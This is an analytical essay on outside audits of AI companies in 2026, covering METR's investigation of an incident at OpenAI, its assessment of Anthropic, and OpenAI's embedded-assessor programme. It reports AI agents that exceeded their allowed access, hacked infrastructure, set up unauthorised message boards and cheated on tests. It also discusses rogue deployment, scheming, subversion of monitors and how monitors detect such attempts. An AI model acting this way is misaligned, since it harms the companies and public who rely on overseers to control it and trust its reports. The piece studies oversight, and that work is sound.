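METR could not tell whether similar events had gone unnoticed, because its transcripts came mostly from a search for one message board, in one test, over one week. An unrelated attack would not have appeared in them.

There were good reasons to look further. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message board entry to May 12 and the agents' first unintended internet access to May 26. One OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know about the board or understand what the communication meant. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that these models had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. In its June post on Sol, METR had found it reassuring that OpenAI caught and reported its models' misconduct. The July attack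 shows that this should have given little reassurance, and under its new agreement METR could not find out what else OpenAI had missed.

The end date also weakened a finding within the investigation's scope. Between July 13 and 19, agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems and gained administrator access to a research cluster. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, the agents might have been able to alter it. METR thought this unlikely but could not check, because it had no transcripts from those days.

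METR could report what the agents wrote about their reasons, but it could not run experiments on the main model to find out which circumstances led them to attack. It might otherwise have removed the impossible tasks, or told the agents that they could stop when stuck, and checked whether they still attacked. Its answer to OpenAI's question about the test is plausible, but it is based on reading transcripts. The exact wording of the agents' instructions is also unclear to outsiders, because METR's answer summarises them and, as Forlini pointed out, OpenAI's technical report leaves out the specific prompt.

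OpenAI had evidence on causes that was outside METR's scope. It reported that elaborate cheating and unauthorised communication both increased during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had rewarded some of the cheating. In a later experiment, it found that the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the hacking test. It also said its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

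These claims matter more for preventing another attack than the number of agents on the board does. METR checked none of them and did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Readers could easily assume otherwise, because the two reports were released together and one was by outsiders.

### Criticism and the case for speed

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, used the investigation in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* as an example of how little authority auditors have. They criticised its small team, six-day length, fixed questions and lack of access to the main model, as well as OpenAI's redaction rights. They added that the incident did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53.

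The criticism is accurate, but it leaves out how much OpenAI did to supply data and computing power. OpenAI raised METR's token limit from 40 million a minute to 400 million, and it replaced a poor sample of transcripts with a nearly complete one after METR pointed out the problem. With more people and more days, METR could have checked more of Sol's work, but it still could not have answered the questions that the agreement excluded.

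METR's report, published three months before the criticism, gives reasons for working quickly. OpenAI's staff were still investigating the incident, so they could answer questions and collect new data. METR thought it "very valuable" to bring in outsiders that early and called the exercise "an excellent precedent". The public received an outside account 36 days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, on the same day as OpenAI's own. A full inquiry into training, safeguards and earlier incidents would have taken much longer.

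This is a good argument for publishing a narrow report first, but not for leaving the other questions out altogether, since METR could have returned to them in a second report. Research also took up only part of the time between the first visit and publication. METR left OpenAI's offices for the last time on August 16 and submitted its draft on August 19. OpenAI returned its last redactions and edits on August 24.

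OpenAI's comments on the drafts went beyond confidentiality. In response, METR corrected errors and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. METR had said that it did not change the tone of the Sol post in response to OpenAI's review in June. In a footnote to the August report, METR acknowledged that it depends on good relationships with companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders to investigate. It said these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, but it stood by its substantive claims.

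METR's concern was realistic. As the newsletter Platformer noted, OpenAI gave the researchers access voluntarily and was not required to make so much public. This pressure probably had little effect on the counts and dates in the report, because METR could tie them to particular records. METR's choices of emphasis and its praise for OpenAI's cooperation deserve more caution.

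## METR's assessment from inside Anthropic

Before the Hugging Face break-in, METR ran a pilot study of AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. It published the results in May 2026 as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR wanted to know whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they keep running and pursue their own goals without the company's permission. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR concluded that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal rogue deployment.

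The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' chains of thought and see non-public evidence about how they controlled their agents. One METR researcher also spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of its monitoring system, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR then wrote a private report for each company. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* reproduces a thread in which METR said the companies could approve which non-public evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control. METR also said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the public report noted. When METR reported on Anthropic again in November, Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence.

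### The September pledge and the October terms

The pilot covered one month. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a permanent arrangement in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". SE Gyges (2026) quotes the proposal to attack it in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. Amodei wanted every frontier company to give "ongoing, employee-like access" to embedded evaluators, who would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how they were trained. He called this the key step in verifying any promise to slow down and compared it to placing supervisors inside banks. He committed Anthropic to it whether or not other companies followed.

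Other companies made a looser promise in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic also signed. They pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A company could meet this pledge by hiring a consultant for a week. The government seemed unlikely to ask for more. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that the White House favoured letting the industry police itself, and that some officials and AI executives considered the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies.

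Anthropic announced its own terms on October 15. It gave six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its risk-assessment team, along with company computers and a place to work. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. It was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. These evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish than METR.

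Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators would see the evidence and share what they could, along with their reasoned conclusions. The public therefore depends heavily on the evaluators' skill. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

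It also makes the evaluators a more attractive target for thieves. METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, mentions two security incidents earlier in 2026. Attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models, and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Having METR's staff work on Anthropic's computers should reduce this risk, but it also makes them more dependent on Anthropic.

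### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its first long assessment of Anthropic on November 5, but did most of the work before the October terms. According to Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. That is roughly 28 person-weeks, compared with the less than four person-weeks that the three investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had spent at OpenAI's offices.

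METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and development. If each model helps build a better successor, progress could become self-reinforcing, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. Testing a finished model can show whether it is good at research tasks, but not how much faster the company now works.

METR reviewed benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, internal training metrics, and data on training compute, staffing and employees' use of AI. It also conducted about 15 interviews with employees. The dates when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff were among the useful records, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). An outsider who tracks progress by public releases misses any model that the company uses but never releases, and assigns the others a later date than when staff began using them.

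Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR, although METR received more than it had expected. METR did not ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models, so in that respect it had less access than OpenAI had given it for Sol. This was reasonable for a study of the company's pace, but it meant METR relied on scores Anthropic had produced.

Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, an improvement on its September release tests of Claude models, when Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries. But Anthropic could still redact any non-public information from the November report, a broader right than the "narrow" one it announced in October. The report therefore shows what long access can produce, but it does not yet test the October terms.

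### How METR estimated the acceleration

METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or AECI. The research group Epoch AI designed the original index to combine results from many benchmarks into one score, so that researchers can compare models that took different tests. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores had risen in two periods:

acceleration = rate of improvement since October 2025 / rate from March 2024 to October 2025

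The answer was about 1.9. If scores had risen by a hypothetical 10 points a year in the earlier period, they would have risen by about 19 points a year since, so Anthropic would have made nearly two years of progress at the old pace in one year.

| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
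| With models from other developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95 percent interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and not the choice of which models to include. The estimate also depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. An index like this has no natural unit, so an analyst has to decide whether the step from hard tasks to very hard ones is as large as the step from easy to moderate. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar problem with METR's time horizons. Different assumptions gave accelerations from 1.1, which is hardly any, to 2.9, and METR said most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

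METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later improvement look too fast, or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Anthropic may also have been progressing unusually slowly in the earlier period, which would exaggerate the acceleration. In the invented example, if its normal pace was 12.5 points a year instead of 10, a recent pace of 19 would be only about 1.5 times as fast. The benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning the best models already get most answers right and have little room to improve.

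Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, meaning tasks with a clear goal and an answer that someone can grade. The newest unreleased models were evidence of a lasting change, because they made a single lucky jump seem less likely. METR also drew on evidence it could not publish. It was unsure how far the gains extend to messier work.

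That seems a fair reading of a wide range of estimates. The evidence for some acceleration is much stronger than the evidence for a doubling, and the benchmark analysis alone would not rule out a much smaller change.

Some accounts of the report left out these qualifications. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, was introduced with the claim that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year ago. METR made its comparison with the average pace over the 19 months to October 2025, and only for well-specified tasks. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) called the range from 1.3 to 3 a confidence interval. METR had presented those numbers more loosely, as values that would not surprise it.

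### How much of the speed-up came from AI

Companies can also speed up by hiring more researchers, buying more chips or having better ideas. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025. It judged that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent.

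If the pace of progress doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. With the same 80 percent share, AI would have added about a quarter of the old pace if the pace had risen to only 1.3 times its old level, and 1.6 times the old pace if it had tripled. METR called the 80 percent figure substantially uncertain, and EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reported that METR had cited no decisive evidence for AI's role.

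In interviews, Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI had contributed. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

In informal emoji polls on Slack, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if that figure were accurate, it would not mean the company was progressing 12 times faster, because an experiment that takes minutes to write may still wait days for computing power, and most ideas fail however quickly someone tries them.

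METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR did not publish such a forecast, and readers can't work one out from the report because Anthropic redacted the details about bottlenecks and forecasts.

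### What Anthropic redacted

METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk. This was progress from the case of Sol, where OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Under the transparency approach it published on October 14, METR keeps the right to say whether a company has redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

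METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Algorithmic progress means getting better results from the same computing power, so it bears on whether AI is helping researchers find better methods. The report also gives no figures for how much each stage of training had sped up, or how much of the speedup was due to AI. METR said some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

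Readers can therefore check some parts of the report much better than others. They can see the benchmark estimate and how it changes under different assumptions. For AI's share of the acceleration, they have a few interview remarks, a poll and METR's judgement. They are given the least evidence for the most worrying finding, that there is no obvious obstacle to further acceleration.

METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own and Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about them. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, and other experts can't look at the same data and argue for a different interpretation. METR acknowledged that people would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

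Ajeya Cotra of METR had warned about this six weeks earlier in a personal post, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She argued that talk of "auditing" was getting ahead of the science. Researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI, and companies do not make standard claims about it that an auditor could confirm or refute. She wrote that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement. Her argument applies well to the November report, since there is no settled way to measure AI's share of research progress either.

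Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said the details could show other labs how to go faster. Even for people who want AI development to slow down, his concern deserves some weight, because a full report might have sped up Anthropic's rivals.

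Anthropic's reason, which METR recorded without endorsing, better justifies keeping the evidence from rivals than keeping it from everyone outside METR. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full text of an audit to the company's board, and sometimes to regulators, which would help. A second evaluator under the same secrecy terms could also examine the hidden evidence and publish whether it agreed with METR.

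Boero (2026) wrote in October, in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, that the company would not be able to silence the evaluators. In November, Anthropic kept most of METR's best evidence from the public, though it did not suppress METR's conclusions.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, where Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the report did not support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of employees, which METR criticised for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

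METR added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR agreed with Anthropic because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. On the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. METR published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make. It told readers to start with the original, which preserves the criticism of the first version even if Anthropic corrects the mistakes.

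The next report came out on August 14 and covered the period to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

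In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

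This is the clearest benefit of METR's access. Anthropic's public sentence was defensible, but it hid how close the company thought it was to the line and how unsure it was. Nobody could have discovered that by testing a model or reading the public report. Access helped METR both find the discrepancy and report it.

However, METR published its review late, 113 days after the end of the period that Anthropic's report covered. Gomez and colleagues cite a usual interval of about the same length between major model releases.

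METR's reviews also covered only part of the August report. Its publication list includes reviews of the sections on automated research and on misalignment in high-stakes settings, where Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web, the most serious disclosure was in the section on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had processed 133 million chats with contractors while its filters against helping people make biological weapons were off. METR specialises in the risk of losing control of AI, so even an excellent METR team would not replace specialists in other risks.

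On November 10, five days after METR's review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold applies whether the company observes the speed-up or expects it. Anthropic said it based its decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

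METR's review may have contributed to that decision, but the dates alone don't show that it did. Anthropic had its own measurements, and its private estimate in August had put it close to the line. A company preparing to sell shares to the public also has legal reasons to disclose such things. The announcement also doesn't show whether METR was right about July, because Anthropic based it on expectations about the future.

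### The dispute over METR's independence

In a harsh post published in September, before the October terms and the November report, SE Gyges argued that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic. Gyges also accused Amodei of bad faith for comparing METR to a banking regulator. METR's disclosures support several of the post's factual points.

METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI lab staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic under the independence rules for accountants. Curi reported that an Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR. Curi also reported that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.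 METR's spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation ended.

A similar conflict arose during the November assessment. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. That was a sensible precaution, but the people best able to judge Anthropic's research are still often people Anthropic would like to hire. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small, and that people from the labs are well suited to evaluating models.

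Gyges's financial argument is weaker. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's funding through a programme at the RAND Corporation to Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, but admits having no proof that anyone intended the money for METR from the start. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees. It names many other donors, and in August it announced about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months, so it is unlikely to soften a report to keep a grant.

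Gyges also counts METR's free tokens as payment, since they would otherwise cost a great deal. They are not ordinary income, because METR uses them for its research, but without them it would have to do less or pay much more. Anthropic's own criteria require evaluators not to be financially or operationally dependent on the company they evaluate. A team that works in Anthropic's offices, on Anthropic's computers, and partly with Anthropic's models only loosely meets the requirement for operational independence. If the auditor uses the model being audited to help with the work, the auditor may also share that model's blind spots.

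METR's small staff limits how much work it can do more than how honest it can be. Gyges puts its total staff at about 35, against thousands at Anthropic, and METR's website lists 25 technical staff. The six people METR had at Anthropic equal about a quarter of that technical staff, so it could not do the same at every leading developer without growing quickly. Gyges went too far in claiming that METR could not even record what Anthropic was doing. With the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, METR answered one difficult question about Anthropic and caught a misleading sentence in the company's public report. But watching for incidents and checking every safety commitment, as Amodei proposed, is a much larger job.

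METR's willingness to criticise is the best evidence in its favour. It called the evidence in the February report inadequate, disagreed with the wording of the August one and told readers how much Anthropic had redacted. But the November finding was not a severe test, because a developer has little reason to punish an auditor for a conclusion its leaders already share. Amodei had warned in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

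Anthropic can also end the arrangement by asking METR to leave. Gyges points out that a company cannot opt out of legally required oversight in this way. METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI told Curi that what the companies were doing was good but depended only on their goodwill.

METR and Anthropic had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Midway through, Anthropic dropped the check, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason, and METR was able to tell the public that the check had been dropped. But METR could not make Anthropic go through with it, even though a company's claims about how much it spends on safety are among the things an embedded auditor would be most useful for checking.

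## OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors

Eleven days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own programme. Anthropic had given METR broad access to study one large question, while OpenAI divided a narrower set of questions among four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, names the four as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit lab that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company that studies their internal workings).

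*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the announcement. All the assessments concern alignment (roughly, whether models do what their developers intend) and the safeguards on models during training and internal use. Depending on what each assessment needed, OpenAI would give the assessors some of the resources its own researchers have, such as checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

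| Assessor | Question | Access | Length | Audience and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would anyone notice? | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and records; approved staff | Four months | Public; two reports, with redactions |
| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Two assessments, in phases | Public, with redactions |
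| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own alignment tests work? | A handful of models; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Six weeks from early December | Public and a board committee; nothing public on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internals reveal about its training? | Model internals during training runs | Continuing | Mainly OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

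Goodfire's agreement is barely an audit. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and OpenAI's own staff will use the findings to make models safer. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work, and the Frontier Model Forum would call it supplementation. It may still do more for safety than the other three agreements, because OpenAI can apply findings immediately, but it gives outsiders little assurance. Mowshowitz also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but OpenAI is still a possible buyer as well as a client.

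METR's agreement fills a gap in its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. In July, OpenAI left out the question of how training had produced the agents' behaviour. METR will now examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can do experiments to provoke misbehaviour. This is a large improvement on the seven fixed questions and the transcripts it had for the earlier investigation, but problems in any other run are out of scope. OpenAI and METR have also reached a preliminary agreement on an assessment of OpenAI's monitors.

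Transluce will review the tests that OpenAI uses to look for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The quality of such tests matters because METR has increasingly relied on developers' own test results. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff can read raw chains of thought and try at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI refused.

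However, Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, such as the one that ran most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed deception in a model like that, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would read about it in the unredacted report, but the public would not.

### Apollo's four claims

Apollo's pilot is the longest of the agreements with a fixed term. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo people will work within OpenAI for four months. If all six work full time, that comes to about 100 person-weeks, compared with 28 for METR's assessment of Anthropic.

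Apollo specialises in scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Researchers use that word for several different things, so Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) narrows the question to subversion: do models ever try to undermine the methods for aligning and controlling them or their successors? An agent that secretly switches off the logs of its own actions would be subverting its developer. Apollo will assess four claims:

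1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

Apollo's first report will cover the claim about training, and its second will cover the other three. Apollo argues that a developer must be able to make all four claims confidently to continue developing frontier AI safely.

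The claims support one another, because a clean record of internal use would mean little if nobody could detect subversive reasoning and a model might have hidden its attempts. The pilot's version of the last claim, that such reasoning would be detectable, is weaker than the version in Apollo's October post, that it "would be detected". A model could write out its plan in plain English, which would be detectable, and still go undetected if no monitor was reading.

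Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the concern that evaluators can get inside a company without learning whether its models are safe. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators use their access to verify or falsify the developer's own safety claims. This partly answers Cotra's complaint about the lack of standard claims to check, and it lets readers see exactly what the auditor was trying to establish. But problems outside those claims can go unexamined. For example, if the claim is that a model won't subvert anyone, evaluators could miss that it helps people make weapons on request.

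The claim about internal use shows how this could work, though the details here are invented and are not Apollo's criteria. Suppose OpenAI's staff ran a model in 10 million sessions over three months.

One clear case would refute the claim, whatever Apollo found in the other 9,999,999 sessions. For example, Apollo might find a session in which an employee asked the model to speed up some code, and the model also disabled a monitor and wrote in its reasoning that it wanted to avoid notice. Apollo would have to check that nobody had told the model to do this and that the session was not a test.

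Supporting the claim is much harder. If Apollo read 3,000 sessions at random and found no attempts, it could be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below about one in 1,000, which would still allow as many as 10,000 attempts across all 10 million sessions. To support a claim of "none", Apollo would need to search every session automatically and measure how many attempts the search misses. It could do this by planting fake attempts in the records and counting how many the search finds. If real attempts were as easy to spot as fake ones, a search that caught 90 percent of the fakes would have a 10 percent chance of missing a single real attempt. If there were three real attempts and the search's misses were unrelated, it would have a 0.1 percent chance of missing them all. A capable model's attempts might well be harder to spot than fake ones.

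The evidence could also leave the claim undecided. Two weeks of records might be missing, or the model might have disabled the monitor without writing down why. OpenAI might also show Apollo only the sessions its own monitors had flagged. Those sessions could refute the claim but could hardly support it, because they would leave out any attempt the monitors missed. METR had this problem in July, when OpenAI chose the first transcripts using a search that METR could not check.

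OpenAI says Apollo's access in the first stage includes "monitoring systems and flagged behaviors", selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of changes to training, and researchers who can explain them. This is a good basis for judging the claim about training, but Apollo would also need unflagged sessions to judge the claim about internal use.

Apollo previously stress-tested the training that OpenAI designed to prevent scheming, and the two organisations studied how models behave when they detect that they are being observed. This experience should help Apollo's staff know where to look for problems, but it may also make it harder for them to criticise methods they helped OpenAI examine.

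### What employees can tell the assessors

Under an attestation rule, Apollo can publish what it learns by talking to OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for two days during a training run. If OpenAI attests to this, Apollo can publish it. If OpenAI does not, Apollo can look for the gap in the monitor's logs and publish what it finds. If the logs no longer exist, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to attest to something relevant and that its conclusion about detection is therefore weaker.

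A fair argument for such a rule is that an employee may misremember or repeat a rumour about another team's work, and a published report would make the remark look like an established fact. The rule also gives Apollo a good reason to look for records. But some important facts about a company are never written down, and in those cases OpenAI decides whether the public learns of them. The right to report a refusal helps, because repeated refusals would look bad, but a reader still could not tell whether OpenAI was withholding something trivial or alarming.

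OpenAI also restricts who talks to Apollo. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. That helps when Apollo knows whom to ask for, but not when an employee wants to report a problem without managers finding out.

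Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She thinks interviews help assessors find their blind spots. METR's interviews at Anthropic support this, since they revealed disagreements among researchers that no benchmark could have shown.

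### The dismissed researchers

OpenAI set these rules soon after a dispute about what its staff had told outsiders. On October 1, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) names them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face attack. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the two outside evaluators that studied the attack.

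On October 8, the three fired researchers published an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees and advisers. They denied mishandling sensitive information and wrote that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal a week earlier. They also accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI replied the next day that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns.

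Neither side has published evidence that would settle what the researchers shared or whether they had permission. Even if OpenAI is right about the breach, the researchers could be right about the effect on everyone else. A company has to be able to enforce confidentiality, and METR itself argued in June that developers share more when they know the details will stay private. But someone whose job is to help outside investigators must constantly judge what to tell them. If colleagues believe they can be fired for a wrong judgement, they will say less.

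The approved list may help the people on it, since they know they are allowed to talk. Everyone else now has more reason to keep quiet, and an auditor can't count the conversations this prevents. In DeAngelo's formula, their silence lowers the chance of finding a problem, and a stronger right to publish would not reverse that.

### The Evaluator Forum's five conditions

Two months before OpenAI's announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum on what makes embedded evaluation credible. The signatories include Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and, in a personal capacity, staff of METR and Transluce. The forum also publishes AEF-1, a standard for evaluators' minimum operating conditions. METR adopted it early, for its Frontier Risk Report, and Transluce will use AEF-1 to document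 its conditions at OpenAI. The letter's five conditions are more demanding than OpenAI's terms in several places.

**Independence.** The letter's condition is that evaluators are not owned or governed by the developer, do no other significant business with it, keep full editorial control and take no payment tied to their findings. Transluce comes close to meeting the condition because it has editorial control and accepts no fee, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and desks. OpenAI must also approve each embedded member of Transluce's staff, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This is reasonable, but "confidentiality" is broad enough that OpenAI could use it to exclude an outspoken critic. Goodfire is furthest from meeting the condition because its main job is to help OpenAI's researchers.

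Developers should embed several organisations across a range of risks and let them say where they disagree. OpenAI has agreements with four organisations, but all of them work on alignment and safeguards, and none works on biological weapons, for instance. They are also studying different questions, so they will rarely be able to contradict one another. Having two teams assess the same claim separately would be a better check on both teams' work.

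The terms on transparency are mixed. Under the letter's conditions, evaluators would have prompt, unfiltered contact with the company's board. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or go directly to the committee, which also gets the full report. This is one of the programme's best features. The letter's conditions would also limit redactions to a few interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security, and put a time limit on the process. But OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property "and other non-public information", which could cover almost anything an embedded assessor learns. Apollo's terms are better, because OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models plainly fails the transparency condition.

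**Protection from retaliation.** The letter calls for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unwelcome finding. Transluce's published terms include neither. Transluce takes no fee, so it has no income from OpenAI to lose. However, the two organizations intend to carry out a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, and they have not settled the details. The prospect of that assessment could give Transluce a reason to be agreeable during the first one.

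Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including frank one-to-one conversations with staff. OpenAI's terms give much less access than this. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

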